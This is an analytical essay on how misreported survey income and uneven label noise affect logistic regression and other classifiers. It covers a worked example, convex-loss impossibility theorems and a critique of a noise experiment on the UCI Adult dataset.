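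Comparisons by race are more complicated because the errors run in both directions. *Response Error in Earnings* (Kim and Tamborini, 2014) compared survey answers about 2004 earnings with tax forms from employers. Black workers with low earnings overstated them more than comparable white workers did, while Black workers with high earnings understated them more. An earlier paper, *Do Survey Data Estimate Earnings Inequality Correctly?* (Kim and Tamborini, 2012), had concluded that this stronger tendency to report earnings closer to the average made surveys understate the earnings gap between Black and white men, especially at lower earnings.

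Gideon, Heggeness and colleagues (2017), in *Examining the Black-White Earnings Differential with Administrative Records*, also found that self-reported earnings understated the gap between Black and white men. Bollinger and colleagues found the same in regressions for 2015 to 2019. In the tax records, Black men earned about 32% less than white men with similar schooling, experience and location, compared with about 26% less in the survey. Among women, the gap was about 6% in both sources.

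Imputation may explain part of the discrepancy. When somebody doesn't answer the earnings question, the Census Bureau fills in a value from a similar respondent, so the recorded label is not one the person reported. It did this for as many as a quarter of workers in the 2000s and 2010s. But imputation cannot explain the whole discrepancy among men, because the discrepancy was even larger among men who had answered in two consecutive years (34% in the tax records and 26% in the survey).

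The tax records may also be wrong. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that more than 30% of them contain some error, probably in most cases because of undeclared earnings. Once they allow for this, the general tendency of low earners to overstate and high earners to understate largely disappears. For example, if someone earned $30,000, including $10,000 in undeclared cash, a truthful survey answer would look like an exaggeration. If undeclared work is more common among low-earning Black men than among comparable white men, part of the racial difference in "errors" could consist of accurate answers, and none of these comparisons rules that out.

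Errors in dollars are also hard to convert into errors in a label such as "earns over $50,000". A wrong amount produces a wrong label only if it and the true amount fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Bound and Krueger found that more than 40% of their respondents reported earnings within 2.5% of the payroll figure, and errors that small can change the label only for people who earn very close to the threshold.

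Two groups can report their earnings equally accurately and still have different rates of label noise. If nobody misstates their earnings by more than 10%, a true high earner can be labeled "low" only if they earn less than about $55,500. If 30% of one group's high earners are below that level, and only 10% of another's, the first group can have three times the rate of high earners mislabeled as low. The chance of a wrong label would also depend on schooling and hours of work, since these affect how close someone's earnings are to the threshold. A model with just two noise rates for each group rules out this dependence.

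If Kim and Tamborini's findings hold up, a survey could understate racial inequality in average earnings and still miss a disproportionate number of Black high earners. Overstatement by low-earning Black workers makes the average racial gap look smaller, but it would rarely raise anyone's reported earnings above $50,000. Understatement by high-earning Black workers could bring some of their reported earnings below that threshold.

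### How much of this is distrust?

Meyer and colleagues describe the fundamental causes of the gaps in reported benefits as unclear. They list distrust of the government as one possible cause, along with stigma, neighbourhood characteristics, and interviewers who have less expertise or are of a different race from the respondent. The two papers they cite on distrust among Black Americans concern medical care and vaccines. Distrust of doctors makes distrust of census interviewers more plausible, but it is not evidence that distrust of interviewers changes people's answers.

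The evidence mostly counts against stigma as an explanation for these differences. Black respondents omit benefits more often and falsely claim them more often, whereas shame should make false claims less common. Omissions are also no rarer for unemployment insurance and private pensions, which carry little shame, than for food stamps. Respondents report more accurately in neighbourhoods where more people receive benefits.

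The first of these arguments also applies to distrust, at least if distrust leads people to conceal benefits. A person who fears what the government might do with an answer has a reason to hide a benefit but no obvious reason to invent one. Hiding a payment from the government that made it also seems odd, although respondents may not think of the Census Bureau and the benefits office as the same body. Concealment fits the raw figures for Hispanic and Asian respondents somewhat better, since their false claims are often no more common than those of white respondents. But after adjusting for income and other characteristics, Hispanic respondents also have more false claims than white respondents for most benefits.

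Distrust might instead make people answer carelessly to end the interview sooner. That would produce errors in both directions, like those seen among Black respondents, but a poor interviewer or a confusing question could produce them too.

Refusal to answer is perhaps the closest available sign of distrust in these data. Bollinger and colleagues compared people who answered the earnings question in two consecutive years with people who answered it in only one. The answers of those who responded only once were further from the tax records. Among men in 1996, their typical error was more than 50% larger, although the difference was much smaller by the 2010s. Non-response and wrong answers are different problems, but they seem to occur in the same people, so the studies of non-response that Chen and colleagues cite are somewhat more relevant than they first appear.

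The averages for the two groups also imply that, of the men who answered at least once, roughly 28% of Black men and 21% of white men skipped the question in the other year. We would expect this difference if distrust led to both silence and error and were more common among Black men. But Bollinger and colleagues list other reasons for skipping the question, including embarrassment and tax evasion. Often the reason is that one member of the household answers for everyone and doesn't know what the others earn, which a man's own distrust can hardly explain.

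Respondents have a stronger motive to hide the truth when asked about illegal drugs. The review *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes a study of Chicago residents in which hair tests indicated considerably more recent cocaine and heroin use than they had admitted. Yet a national study that used urine tests concluded that most people aged 12 to 25 had reported their recent drug use accurately. How much people hide from interviewers depends on the question and the setting.

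The tests also make errors. In a follow-up survey, self-reports gave a higher estimate of marijuana use than the tests did, which researchers took as a sign that hair tests miss marijuana use. If a test missed drug use more often in one racial group than in another, the groups would appear to differ in honesty even if they were equally honest.

To test the trust explanation properly, researchers would need to measure how much each respondent trusts the government and check whether this predicts errors among people of the same race. The controls that Meyer and colleagues list from existing studies, such as family size, income and citizenship, do not include trust. Researchers could also assign interviewers at random and see whether the gaps depend on who asks the questions. There is good evidence that surveys miss more benefits among Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents and contain more false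 reports of receiving them from Black respondents, and fairly good evidence that women misreport their earnings less than men. The evidence that distrust causes any of these differences is only circumstantial.

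## Why logistic regression can fail when noise is uneven

With enough data, a flexible enough model that uses group membership as an input can classify people without being affected by differences in symmetric noise rates. These differences often do affect logistic regression, even with unlimited data. Uneven noise weakens the pattern in some people's labels more than in others', and a linear model has only one set of weights to fit both patterns. Training finds the weights that bring predictions closest to the probabilities of the recorded labels, even if they put some people on the wrong side of the threshold.

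### Noise as a change of weights

The first step is easiest to see with labels written as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Let f(x) be the true label of a person with features x, assumed for the moment to depend on the features alone, and let r(x) be that person's noise rate. The recorded label y is f(x) with probability 1 − r(x) and −f(x) with probability r(x), so its average is

(1 − r(x)) f(x) − r(x) f(x) = (1 − 2r(x)) f(x).

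Chen and colleagues draw the consequence for any pattern g(x), such as having a degree:

average of y·g(x) = average of (1 − 2r(x))·f(x)·g(x).

The left side measures how closely the recorded labels follow the pattern, and the right side measures the same thing for the true labels, in a population where each person counts 1 − 2r(x) times. Someone with a noise rate of 0.4 counts as 0.2 of a person, and someone with correct labels counts fully. If 900 people have a noise rate of 0.4 and 100 have correct labels, the 900 count as 180, so the 100 go from 10% of the population to 36%.

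On this account, a minority with correct labels ought to gain from noise in everyone else's. It can lose because the reweighting applies to only part of the loss. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, showed that the log loss splits into a part that ignores the labels and a part that is linear in them. With z for the weighted sum, the loss on one record is

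log(1 + e^(−yz)) = ½[log(1 + e^(−z)) + log(1 + e^z)] − ½yz.

The part in brackets is smallest at z = 0 and grows in both directions, so it penalises confident scores whatever the label. The last part rewards scores that agree with the label. Noise affects only the last part, multiplying the average reward by 1 − 2r(x). At a noise rate of 0.4, the average reward for a confident score falls to a fifth of its former value, while the penalty stays the same. The best scores for people with noisy labels therefore move towards zero. If these people are the majority, the weights they share with everyone else shrink too.

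### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 900 belong to a majority and 100 to a minority. A quarter of the majority and 12% of the minority hold a degree. In both groups, the probability of being a high earner is 0.8 with a degree and 0.05 without one. If noise flips 40% of the majority's labels at random and none of the minority's, the probability that a majority member is labeled a high earner becomes 0.56 with a degree and 0.41 without one.

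The logistic regression has a constant, a degree term and a group term:

z = b + w·(degree) + m·(minority).

With correct labels the model fits perfectly. The weight w is 4.33 and m is zero, because a degree makes the same difference in both groups. With the noisy labels it cannot fit perfectly. Call its predictions p₁ for majority members with a degree, p₂ for majority members without one, p₃ for minority members with a degree and p₄ for minority members without one. At the lowest log loss the slope for each weight is zero, which means that the predicted and recorded numbers of high earners agree in the majority, in the minority and among all degree holders:

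225p₁ + 675p₂ = 225 × 0.56 + 675 × 0.41 = 402.75

12p₃ + 88p₄ = 12 × 0.8 + 88 × 0.05 = 14

225p₁ + 12p₃ = 225 × 0.56 + 12 × 0.8 = 135.6

The fourth equation comes from the shared weight. The sum z equals log(p/(1 − p)), known as the log-odds, and a degree must add the same amount w to it in both groups:

log-odds(p₁) − log-odds(p₂) = log-odds(p₃) − log-odds(p₄) = w

The solution is b = −0.41, w = 0.77 and m = −1.53.

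| Group | People | True probability | Recorded probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, degree | 225 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Majority, no degree | 675 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Minority, degree | 12 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Minority, no degree | 88 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The prediction for minority members with a degree falls from 0.80 to 0.24, although every one of their labels is correct. Before the noise, the classifier found 9.6 of the minority's 14 high earners on average, a true positive rate of 69%, and now it finds none. The majority's true positive rate is still 84%. Accuracy on the true labels drops only from 91.4% to 90.7%.

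The third equation shows how the smaller group loses out. The model underestimates the probability for each of the 12 minority degree holders by 0.56, a total of 6.7. It overestimates the probability for each of the 225 majority degree holders by only 0.03, which also adds up to 6.7. A higher weight on the degree would move the predictions for the 12 closer to their recorded probability but move those for the 225 further from theirs.

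The group term is negative because the second equation requires the minority's predictions to average 14%. With w at 0.77, if minority members with a degree had a prediction of 0.5, those without one would have a prediction of 0.32, and the minority's average would be 34%. The model can reach 14% only by lowering its predictions for the whole group.

The harm begins well below a noise rate of 40%. These are the fitted values for several noise rates in the majority's labels, with the minority's labels always correct.

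| Majority noise rate | Weight on degree | Majority member with a degree | Minority member with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 2.94 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 2.08 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The minority's degree holders cross the threshold at a rate of about 17%.

### The right decisions with the wrong probabilities

A model is misspecified when no setting of its weights fits the process that produced the data. Here the noise alone causes the misspecification. A degree raises the log-odds by 0.61 in the majority's recorded labels and by 4.33 in the minority's, but the model can give a degree only one weight for both groups.

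The linear rule that the model learned from correct labels still makes all the right decisions. This makes the example a case of Massart noise with a bound of one half, which Diakonikolas and colleagues point out is also called "benign noise". It still harms logistic regression, which is fitted to match probabilities as well as decisions.

A learner that minimized the number of mistakes instead of log loss would choose the right rule even from the noisy labels, because that rule disagrees with about 383 of the 1,000 recorded labels and the fitted rule disagrees with about 390. Log loss reverses the order. The fitted model has an average loss of 0.647, while the best setting that gives minority degree holders a predicted probability of at least 0.5 has a loss of 0.655. That setting improves the fit for the 12 minority degree holders but worsens it by more for the 88 other members of the minority,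 and it also worsens the fit for the majority.

An analyst could detect this failure without knowing anything about the noise, but would have to look at group and education together. Among minority degree holders, 80% have a recorded label of "high", while the model predicts 24%. Checking the minority as a whole would not reveal the problem, because the recorded labels and the predictions both average 14%.

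### Changing the model, or changing whose labels are noisy

Adding a degree-by-group term, which equals 1 for minority members with a degree and 0 for everyone else, fixes the example by allowing a degree to have a different weight in each group. The model then has four adjustable numbers for four kinds of people, so it fits the recorded probabilities exactly (0.56 and 0.41 in the majority, 0.80 and 0.05 in the minority) and makes the correct decision for all four.

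Removing the group term also works here. The model then predicts 0.57 for everyone with a degree and 0.37 for everyone without one, which again leads to the right decisions. But this is safe only because the two groups have the same true probabilities.

Flipping 40% of the minority's labels too would also prevent this failure. Both groups would then have recorded probabilities of 0.56 for degree holders and 0.41 for people without degrees. The model would fit these exactly, so minority degree holders would get a prediction of 0.56. If the noise started out uniform in this way, correcting only the minority's labels would make the classifier reject all of the minority's high earners.

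If only the minority's labels are noisy, again at 40%, the model without the extra term gives a degree a weight of about 4.05, close to its proper value, because the majority's labels are correct.

| Group | True probability | Recorded probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, degree | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Majority, no degree | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Minority, degree | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
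| Minority, no degree | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Every decision at a cut-off of 0.5 is correct, but the predicted probabilities for the minority are far too high. The model estimates a 35% chance of a high income for members without a degree, seven times the true rate, and an average of 43% for the whole minority instead of 14%. A lender using a cut-off of 0.3 would approve every member of the group.

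In this example, decisions about the minority are more at risk from noise in the majority's labels than from noise in the minority's own. The majority is large enough to set the shared weight, so noise in its labels distorts that weight for everyone. The minority's labels mainly affect its own group term.

### The two-cloud experiment

Removing noise from part of the data can therefore cause a learner that tolerates uniform noise to fail. Chen and colleagues call this surprising, since the change seems helpful, and they attribute the failure to methods that are too finely tuned to a single noise rate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also note that less noise gives a learner more information, so one might expect the problem to get easier.

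Chen and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with two features, x₁ and x₂. Half of the points came from a round cloud in which both features had a variance of 1 and were uncorrelated. The other half came from a long, thin cloud with the same centre, where x₁ had a variance of 8, x₂ had a variance of 0.024, and their covariance was 0.1. If a point had x₂ above 0.3, they flipped its label with some probability. All other labels stayed correct. They tried nine probabilities from 5% to 45%, with 50 runs for each. In each run, they drew 1,250 points, trained on 1,000 and tested on the other 250. They then repeated everything with uniform noise. The test labels were noisy too.

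About 38% of the round cloud has x₂ above 0.3, compared with less than 3% of the thin cloud. Even at the highest setting, uneven noise makes only about 9% of the labels wrong, compared with 45% for uniform noise. Logistic regression did about as well as a method designed for uneven noise when the noise was uniform, especially at high rates. Under uneven noise, both logistic regression and gradient descent on a loss designed for uniform noise did significantly worse than that method.

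Chen and colleagues explain that the cleaner part of the data lies mostly perpendicular to the direction that determines the true label. Reducing the noise there creates a misleading correlation that pulls the learner in the wrong direction.

The paper gives the sign of x₁ as the true label, which doesn't fit this explanation. Flips that depend only on x₂ would then affect both sides of the round cloud equally, and logistic regression with unlimited data would put almost no weight on x₂. The explanation does work if the true label is the sign of x₂. The thin cloud then stretches at right angles to the true direction, its labels are almost all correct, and x₁ is slightly correlated with them, so a linear learner relies too much on x₁. The paper's use of x₁ is probably a mistake, but anyone repeating the experiment should check it first.

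### Could a different loss solve the problem?

The log loss is one of many surrogate losses. Theorists have two negative results on whether another surrogate would do better, one for uniform noise and one for uneven noise.

The older result comes from Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. They studied boosting, which combines many simple rules into a weighted vote, but their theorem applies to any linear rule that minimises a smooth, convex loss that never rises as the score moves further to the correct side and falls towards zero for very confident correct scores. The log loss meets these conditions. For every such loss and every uniform noise rate above zero and below one half, there is a dataset of four points that some linear rule classifies perfectly, but the linear rule with the lowest loss on the noisy labels misclassifies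 two of them.

All four points have the true label +1. One lies at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. The sign of x₁ classifies all of them correctly. For the log loss with 10% noise, γ = 0.04 is small enough. Logistic regression without a constant then chooses weights of about 2.75 on x₁ and 4.50 on x₂. The two points at (0.04, −0.04) get a weighted sum of −0.07 and a prediction of 0.48, so the rule misclassifies both. (Allowing a constant doesn't help if the dataset also contains the mirror image of each point with the label −1.)

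Long and Servedio explain the failure as a trade-off between many errors with small losses and a few with large ones. A large weight on x₁ would produce a very large loss on the copies of the point at (1, 0) with flipped labels, because that point is far from the dividing line. The learner therefore keeps this weight moderate and uses x₂ to improve the fit for the point at (0.04, 0.2), which worsens the fit for the two points on the other side. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the size of the weights prevents such failures.

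So uneven noise isn't the only kind that can defeat logistic regression. But for uniform noise, a suitable convex loss does exist, at least when no point lies too close to the true dividing line. One version charges 1 − λ for each unit of score on the wrong side of the line and pays back λ for each unit on the right side. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, show that the average loss at any point is then

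(chance that the recorded label disagrees with the rule − λ) × (size of the score).

Suppose the noise rate is 0.4 everywhere and λ is 0.4. A correct decision has an expected loss of zero, because the noisy label disagrees with it with probability 0.4, which equals λ. A wrong decision has an expected loss of 0.2 per unit of score, because the probability of disagreement is 0.6, which exceeds λ by 0.2. The true rule therefore has the lowest possible expected loss.

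If some of the points have no noise, a correct decision about one of them has a loss of −0.4 per unit of distance from the line. The learner can therefore lower its total loss by pushing clean points further from the line, even though it already classifies them correctly. Moving one clean point a unit further out lowers the loss by 0.4, which is enough to offset misclassifying two noisy points at a distance of one unit each. The loss worked because it cancelled a known amount of noise, so it overcorrects wherever there is less.

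Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos prove that no other choice of convex loss avoids this kind of trouble. Their theorem fixes any decreasing convex loss and any noise bound η below one half. It then supplies a dataset with Massart noise, in which all points lie within a distance of 1 from the origin and at least γ from the true dividing line. On this dataset, the linear rule with the lowest average loss misclassifies a share of at least

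η/(8γ) or one half, whichever is smaller.

With a noise bound of 0.2 and γ = 0.05, the share is one half, which is no better than guessing.

The proof handles two kinds of loss separately. The first kind has a much steeper slope for confident mistakes than for equally confident successes. For these losses, the proof places noise on one point, and the occasional flipped labels there push the line so far that it misclassifies a second point whose labels are all correct. This resembles what happens to the minority in the degree example.

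Other losses have more similar slopes on the two sides. They keep falling as the scores of points already on the right side rise, so the learner raises those scores and does worse on other points. The dataset in this part of the proof contains no noise.

The 2019 proof limits the overall size of the weights, as some forms of regularisation do, whereas Long and Servedio's main result allows weights of any size. Since uniform noise is a special case of Massart noise, Long and Servedio's result already shows that ordinary logistic regression can fail under Massart noise. The 2019 theorem covers losses that theirs does not, such as the hinge loss and the loss with the parameter λ.

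Relying only on confident predictions doesn't fully avoid the problem either. Diakonikolas and colleagues show in a second theorem that the error can remain proportional to the noise bound even among points far from the fitted line.

A loss can also be robust to noise and still classify poorly. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) examines the "unhinged" loss, 1 − yz, whose only non-constant term is linear in the label. Uniform noise at rate r multiplies that term by 1 − 2r for everyone, so with a limit on the size of the weights, the best rule stays the same. But on one simple dataset with perfect labels, that rule is right only half the time, no better than guessing. Uneven noise removes even this robustness, because it multiplies the term by different amounts for different people.

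These theorems rely on datasets constructed to make a given loss fail, so they don't show that logistic regression usually fails. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) find less extreme failures when the data are spread out fairly regularly. Even on such data, the error of logistic regression can be of the order of the square root of the best linear rule's error. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, logistic regression can be wrong about 10% of the time, up to a constant factor. Under a further smoothness condition, its error is roughly proportional to that of the best rule. Without that condition, one additional round of training with the hinge loss achieves the same.

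The theorems also do not rule out methods that change the loss during training. Chen and colleagues' own method does this by repeatedly giving more weight to regions where the current rule performs badly.

### Would a more flexible model escape?

The degree-by-group term suggests that the problem is the linear model rather than the loss. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue the same in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, against the usual reading of Long and Servedio's theorem. They designed a boosting algorithm that can build linear rules, decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers from the same loss, and tested it on Long and Servedio's points. With linear rules, it was right only half the time once γ was small enough. With trees and nearest neighbours, it found the best possible predictions at every noise level they tried. Both results held for all four losses tested, including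 the log loss.

This is good evidence that a convex loss alone doesn't cause the failure. Linear rules alone don't cause it either, because a linear rule that minimised the number of recorded mistakes would have succeeded in the degree example. The failure requires both a restricted model and a loss that measures something other than the number of mistakes. In practice the model is easier to change than the loss, since minimising mistakes directly is computationally hard.

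Chen and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did well on the two clouds under uneven noise. Shallow trees worked better than deep ones, so they limited the depth to five. They don't rule out that forests would also fail on more elaborate artificial data.

This suggests that flexibility has a drawback. Mansour and colleagues train their trees on every possible case, so they don't need to consider how well the trees would predict for new people. With real data, this does need to be considered, and it matters most for small groups.

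In the degree example, fitting a separate model to each group has the same effect as adding the extra term. In a sample of 1,000, the minority's model is fitted to 12 records of degree holders. If the labels are correct, there is only about a 2% chance that six or fewer of the 12 are recorded as high earners, in which case the model fails to predict "high" for degree holders.

If the minority's labels have 40% noise, like everyone else's, the recorded probability for its degree holders is only 0.56.

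| Total sample | Minority degree holders | Chance that at most half are recorded as high earners |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 120 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | below 0.01% |

A shared model would do much better in the small sample because it could also learn the value of a degree from the majority's 225 degree holders. So separate models are safer when noise is uneven, and a shared model is safer when noise is uniform and the minority is small.

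Real datasets have many more features than this, so they often contain few records for each combination of features. The Adult data include about 4,700 African Americans, but a model that gives every occupation, level of education and marital status its own weight for each group still has to estimate some of those weights from a handful of people. Regularisation, which pulls poorly supported weights towards zero, would help with the random errors. But if it pulls the group-specific terms all the way to zero, the result is the shared model again.

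*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) analyses a further weakness of very flexible models. A large neural network can memorise its training data, so its predictions for a given kind of person reproduce the mix of labels recorded for that kind. Memorised noise does the most total damage among common kinds of people, but their labels are also the easiest to correct. For rare kinds, Liu proves that two standard corrections for label noise have a substantial chance of making predictions worse than memorising would.

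Separate models also help only if the noise rate depends on group membership. If labels are noisier for some neighbourhoods or occupations than for others, each racial group's model is still a linear model trained on unevenly noisy labels, and the same compromise can occur within the group.

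## The experiment on the UCI Adult dataset

Chen and colleagues used census data to test whether noise in the majority's labels can hurt a minority whose own labels are correct. They found that it can, but the noise was artificial and extreme. The experiment therefore shows that this harm is possible with real people's records, but not how common it is.

### The people in the data

According to UCI, the 48,842 records in the Adult dataset cover only people over 16 who had some income and worked some hours a week, so they describe people with jobs rather than adults in general.

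Chen and colleagues chose African Americans, women and immigrants as target groups. They counted everyone whose native country is not the United States as an immigrant, so this group may include some people whose native country is missing from the file. The rates below follow from the population shares they report.

| Target group | Share of all records | High earners in the group | High earners among everyone else |
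|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 9.6% | 12.5% | 25.1% |
| Women | 33.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Immigrants | 10.3% | 19.4% | 24.4% |

### Four learners and five noise rates

For each target group, Chen and colleagues left the group's labels unchanged and flipped everyone else's with a probability of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40%. They flipped high-earner and low-earner labels at the same rate.

They then trained four learners. Three produce linear classifiers: logistic regression, gradient descent on the LeakyRelu loss (the loss from the previous section that suits a single known noise rate), and their own method, Filtertron, which repeatedly refocuses training on people whom the current rule handles badly. The fourth was a random forest, with a maximum depth of 20 instead of five because deeper trees worked better here than on the artificial data.

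They tested the learners with five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the records into fifths and testing on each fifth in turn after training on the other four. They repeated this five times with fresh random flips, so each noise rate had 25 runs per learner. In each run they measured accuracy over the whole test set and the share of the target group's high earners that the classifier recognised.

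They also flipped labels in the test set. This doesn't affect the second measure, because the target group's labels are never flipped, but it makes the first hard to interpret.

### How the noise widens the recorded gap

Chen and colleagues expected harm because most people in the data are low earners. Of 1,000 people who are not African American, about 251 are high earners and 749 are low earners. A noise rate of 40% mislabels about 100 of the high earners as low and about 300 of the low earners as high. The number of recorded high earners therefore rises from 251 to about 450, two thirds of whom are actually low earners. The labels of African Americans do not change, so they look much poorer in comparison.

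In general, if a share q of everyone else are high earners and their labels flip at rate r, their recorded share is

(1 − r)q + r(1 − q) = q + r(1 − 2q),

so the gap between them and the target group grows by r(1 − 2q). For African Americans, it grows by almost half a percentage point for each point of noise.

| Noise rate outside the group | Recorded high earners, others | Recorded high earners, African Americans | Gap in points |
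|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.1% | 12.5% | 13 |
| 10% | 30.1% | 12.5% | 18 |
| 20% | 35.1% | 12.5% | 23 |
| 30% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 28 |
| 40% | 45.0% | 12.5% | 33 |

The gap between women and men grows from 20 to 35 points at 40% noise, and the gap between immigrants and everyone else grows from 5 to 25.

The wide gap hurts a linear model because the noise also shrinks the weights that all groups share, as in the degree example. The predictions for African Americans have to average about 12.5%, and when the weights are small, few of those predictions can exceed 50%.

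### What the learners found

For all three target groups, the four learners had very similar accuracy on the whole test set. But Filtertron correctly identified a noticeably larger share of the target group's high earners than logistic regression or gradient descent on the LeakyRelu loss, and about the same share as the random forest. Chen and colleagues plot the results as curves and give no table of values, so the exact size of the difference is hard to state.

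They also report that gradient descent on the LeakyRelu loss had the highest false negative rate outside the target group, which they call particularly problematic given how poorly it did within the group. It is unclear what this rate measures. If it covers everyone outside the group whose test label is "high" after the flipping, then at 40% noise in the African American experiment, two thirds of those people are really low earners, and a perfect classifier would appear to have a false negative rate of 67%.

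The groups are large enough for only a rough comparison. The data include nearly 600 African American high earners, with about 117 in each test set. If a classifier correctly identifies 60% of them, the standard error of that rate in a single test set is about 4.5 percentage points. For women, with about 350 high earners in each test set, it is about 2.6 points.

### Hiding race, sex or origin

An analyst may not have demographic information, or may have to remove it for legal reasons. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment but removed the relevant field (race, sex or native country) after flipping the labels.

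Leaving out the group term restored the right decisions in the worked example with degrees, but here logistic regression's false negative rate among African Americans still rose dramatically with the noise rate. The failure seems to have been less extreme than in the main experiment, judging by the scales of the plots, which go down to zero in the main experiment but have no mark below 0.5 in the rerun. Gradient descent on the LeakyRelu loss no longer broke down. At high noise rates it had the lowest false negative rate of the four, though its overall accuracy was slightly lower.

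Chen and colleagues don't explain why logistic regression kept failing. One possibility is that the remaining features partly reveal race, so a linear rule can still treat African Americans differently. The link is clearer for sex, because the "relationship" feature has the values "husband" and "wife". The worked example also assumed that people with a degree have the same chance of a high income in both groups, which may not be true of real people.

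### What similar accuracy means on noisy test labels

The finding that all four learners were about equally accurate is weaker than it sounds, because noise in the test labels shrinks differences in measured accuracy. With the original labels, a rule that predicts "low" for everyone is right 76.1% of the time, about 24 points below a perfect classifier. With 40% noise outside the African American group, the rule agrees with 58.1% of the test labels and the perfect classifier with 63.8%, a gap of less than 6 points.

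At this noise rate, two classifiers' accuracies outside the target group differ by only a fifth as much on the noisy labels as on the original ones. If one classifies 85% of these people correctly and the other 80%, their accuracies on the noisy labels differ by only one percentage point. Chen and colleagues chose this measure because their theorems concern error on noisy labels, which is a reasonable way to test a theorem. But someone choosing a classifier would want to know its accuracy on the original labels, which would have been easy to compute because the experimenters had those labels.

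The experiment measured the target group's true positive rate, but not how many of its low earners the classifiers wrongly labelled "high". A rule that predicts "high" for every African American would have a perfect true positive rate. African American low earners make up 8.4% of the data, so if Filtertron had misclassified an extra 10% of them, its overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.84 points, which would be difficult to see in a plot. Its advantage may therefore have come partly from predicting "high" more freely.

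For logistic regression, Chen and colleagues say that they used very little regularisation, but the strength they give is the number of records divided by 50, roughly 800 to 1,000 times the default in scikit-learn, the library they used. They also let the program stop at a tolerance of 0.1, a thousand times looser than the default. A strong penalty shrinks the weights, as the noise does, so it could have made the failure worse. The formula may be a misprint, and they do report that more regularisation lowered accuracy. Their code is public, so this would be easy to check.

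The Adult experiment also lacks a control in which everyone's labels flip at the same rate. Chen and colleagues ran that comparison on the artificial clouds but don't report one here. Without it, we can't tell how much of the damage on Adult came from the noise being uneven and how much from the total amount of noise.

### Noise on the majority

Chen and colleagues motivate the experiment with groups that distrust a system and therefore report less accurately about themselves. The experiment reverses this, with perfect labels for the minority and noisy labels for everyone else. The two situations can have quite different effects, as the degree example showed.

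The design is closer to what we know about women, who usually report their earnings more accurately than men, but the real difference is far smaller than that between no errors and 40% errors. It is also hard to imagine a survey recording 40% of low earners as high earners. A more realistic case might be an agency that carefully corrects one group's records and neglects the rest.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Chen and colleagues was not sure that misreporting due to low trust should count as Massart noise. The doubt is reasonable, since real error rates can exceed the one-half limit, as they did for Hispanic recipients of unemployment insurance. The reviewer also called the connection to fairness "somewhat underdeveloped" and wanted to see the method tested on data known to contain such misreporting.

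Chen and colleagues largely agree. In their *Author Response*, they call the results striking but "only a proof-of-concept", because they added the noise themselves. They write that a truly compelling demonstration would use real data on which their method is demonstrably fairer.

The experiment treats the original Adult labels as correct, but they come from survey answers, which already contain errors. A noise rate of zero therefore means only no added noise. If the survey recorded some African American high earners as low earners, the experiment would not count them as missed high earners.

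### The $50,000 threshold

Ding and colleagues criticise Adult mainly for its income threshold. The median American income in 1994 was $26,000, so $50,000 was a high threshold, particularly for Black people and women. To find out how much the threshold matters, they rebuilt a slightly larger version of the dataset (49,531 records) with incomes in dollars, and tried thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000.

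The accuracy of a standard classifier, the differences in its treatment of groups, and the accuracy lost by reducing those differences all varied substantially with the income threshold. Methods that equalise true positive rates, or the rates of positive predictions, lost much more accuracy with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. At high thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that comparisons of true positive rates became very uncertain. Ding and colleagues conclude that the $50,000 threshold often understates and misrepresents the broader picture.

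In the noise experiment, the choice of income threshold could change the direction of the harm. Symmetric noise pulls a group's recorded rate of high earners towards 50%, so it raises the majority's rate in Adult, where only a quarter of the majority are above the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold made 70% of the majority and 60% of the minority "high earners". Noise of 40% in the majority's labels would reduce its recorded rate to 54%, and the minority would look richer. A linear classifier might then predict "high" too often for the minority. Chen and colleagues tried only $50,000, so their finding of missed high earners may not extend to labels that most people have.

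### Newer census data

Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome from the American Community Survey to replace Adult. The national version for 2018 has 1,664,500 records. It keeps the $50,000 threshold, but because of inflation and wage growth, more people now earn above it, about 37% of those in the dataset. By the formula above, 40% noise would raise a rate of 37% by about 10 points, compared with 20 points for the majority in Adult. If the recorded gap is an important cause of the harm, the same experiment should produce a milder effect on ACSIncome.

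The closest study to a replication is *Multigroup Robustness* by Hu, Peale and Shen (2024). They used the 2018 ACSIncome records for 20,667 people in Louisiana, 23.5% of them Black. In their main test, they relabelled a growing share of white male low earners as high earners and looked at the predictions for white women, Black men and Black women, whose labels they left unchanged. They also tried changing labels in the other direction and in both directions at once.

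As the noise increased, logistic regression's average prediction for the groups whose labels were unchanged moved away from their true average, becoming too high or too low depending on the direction of the label changes. Flipping white women's labels in both directions, which is most like what Chen and colleagues did, had a large effect on the Black groups. Noise in Black men's labels had a much smaller effect on other groups, because Black men are a smaller part of the data. This fits the idea that large groups mostly determine the weights that all groups share.

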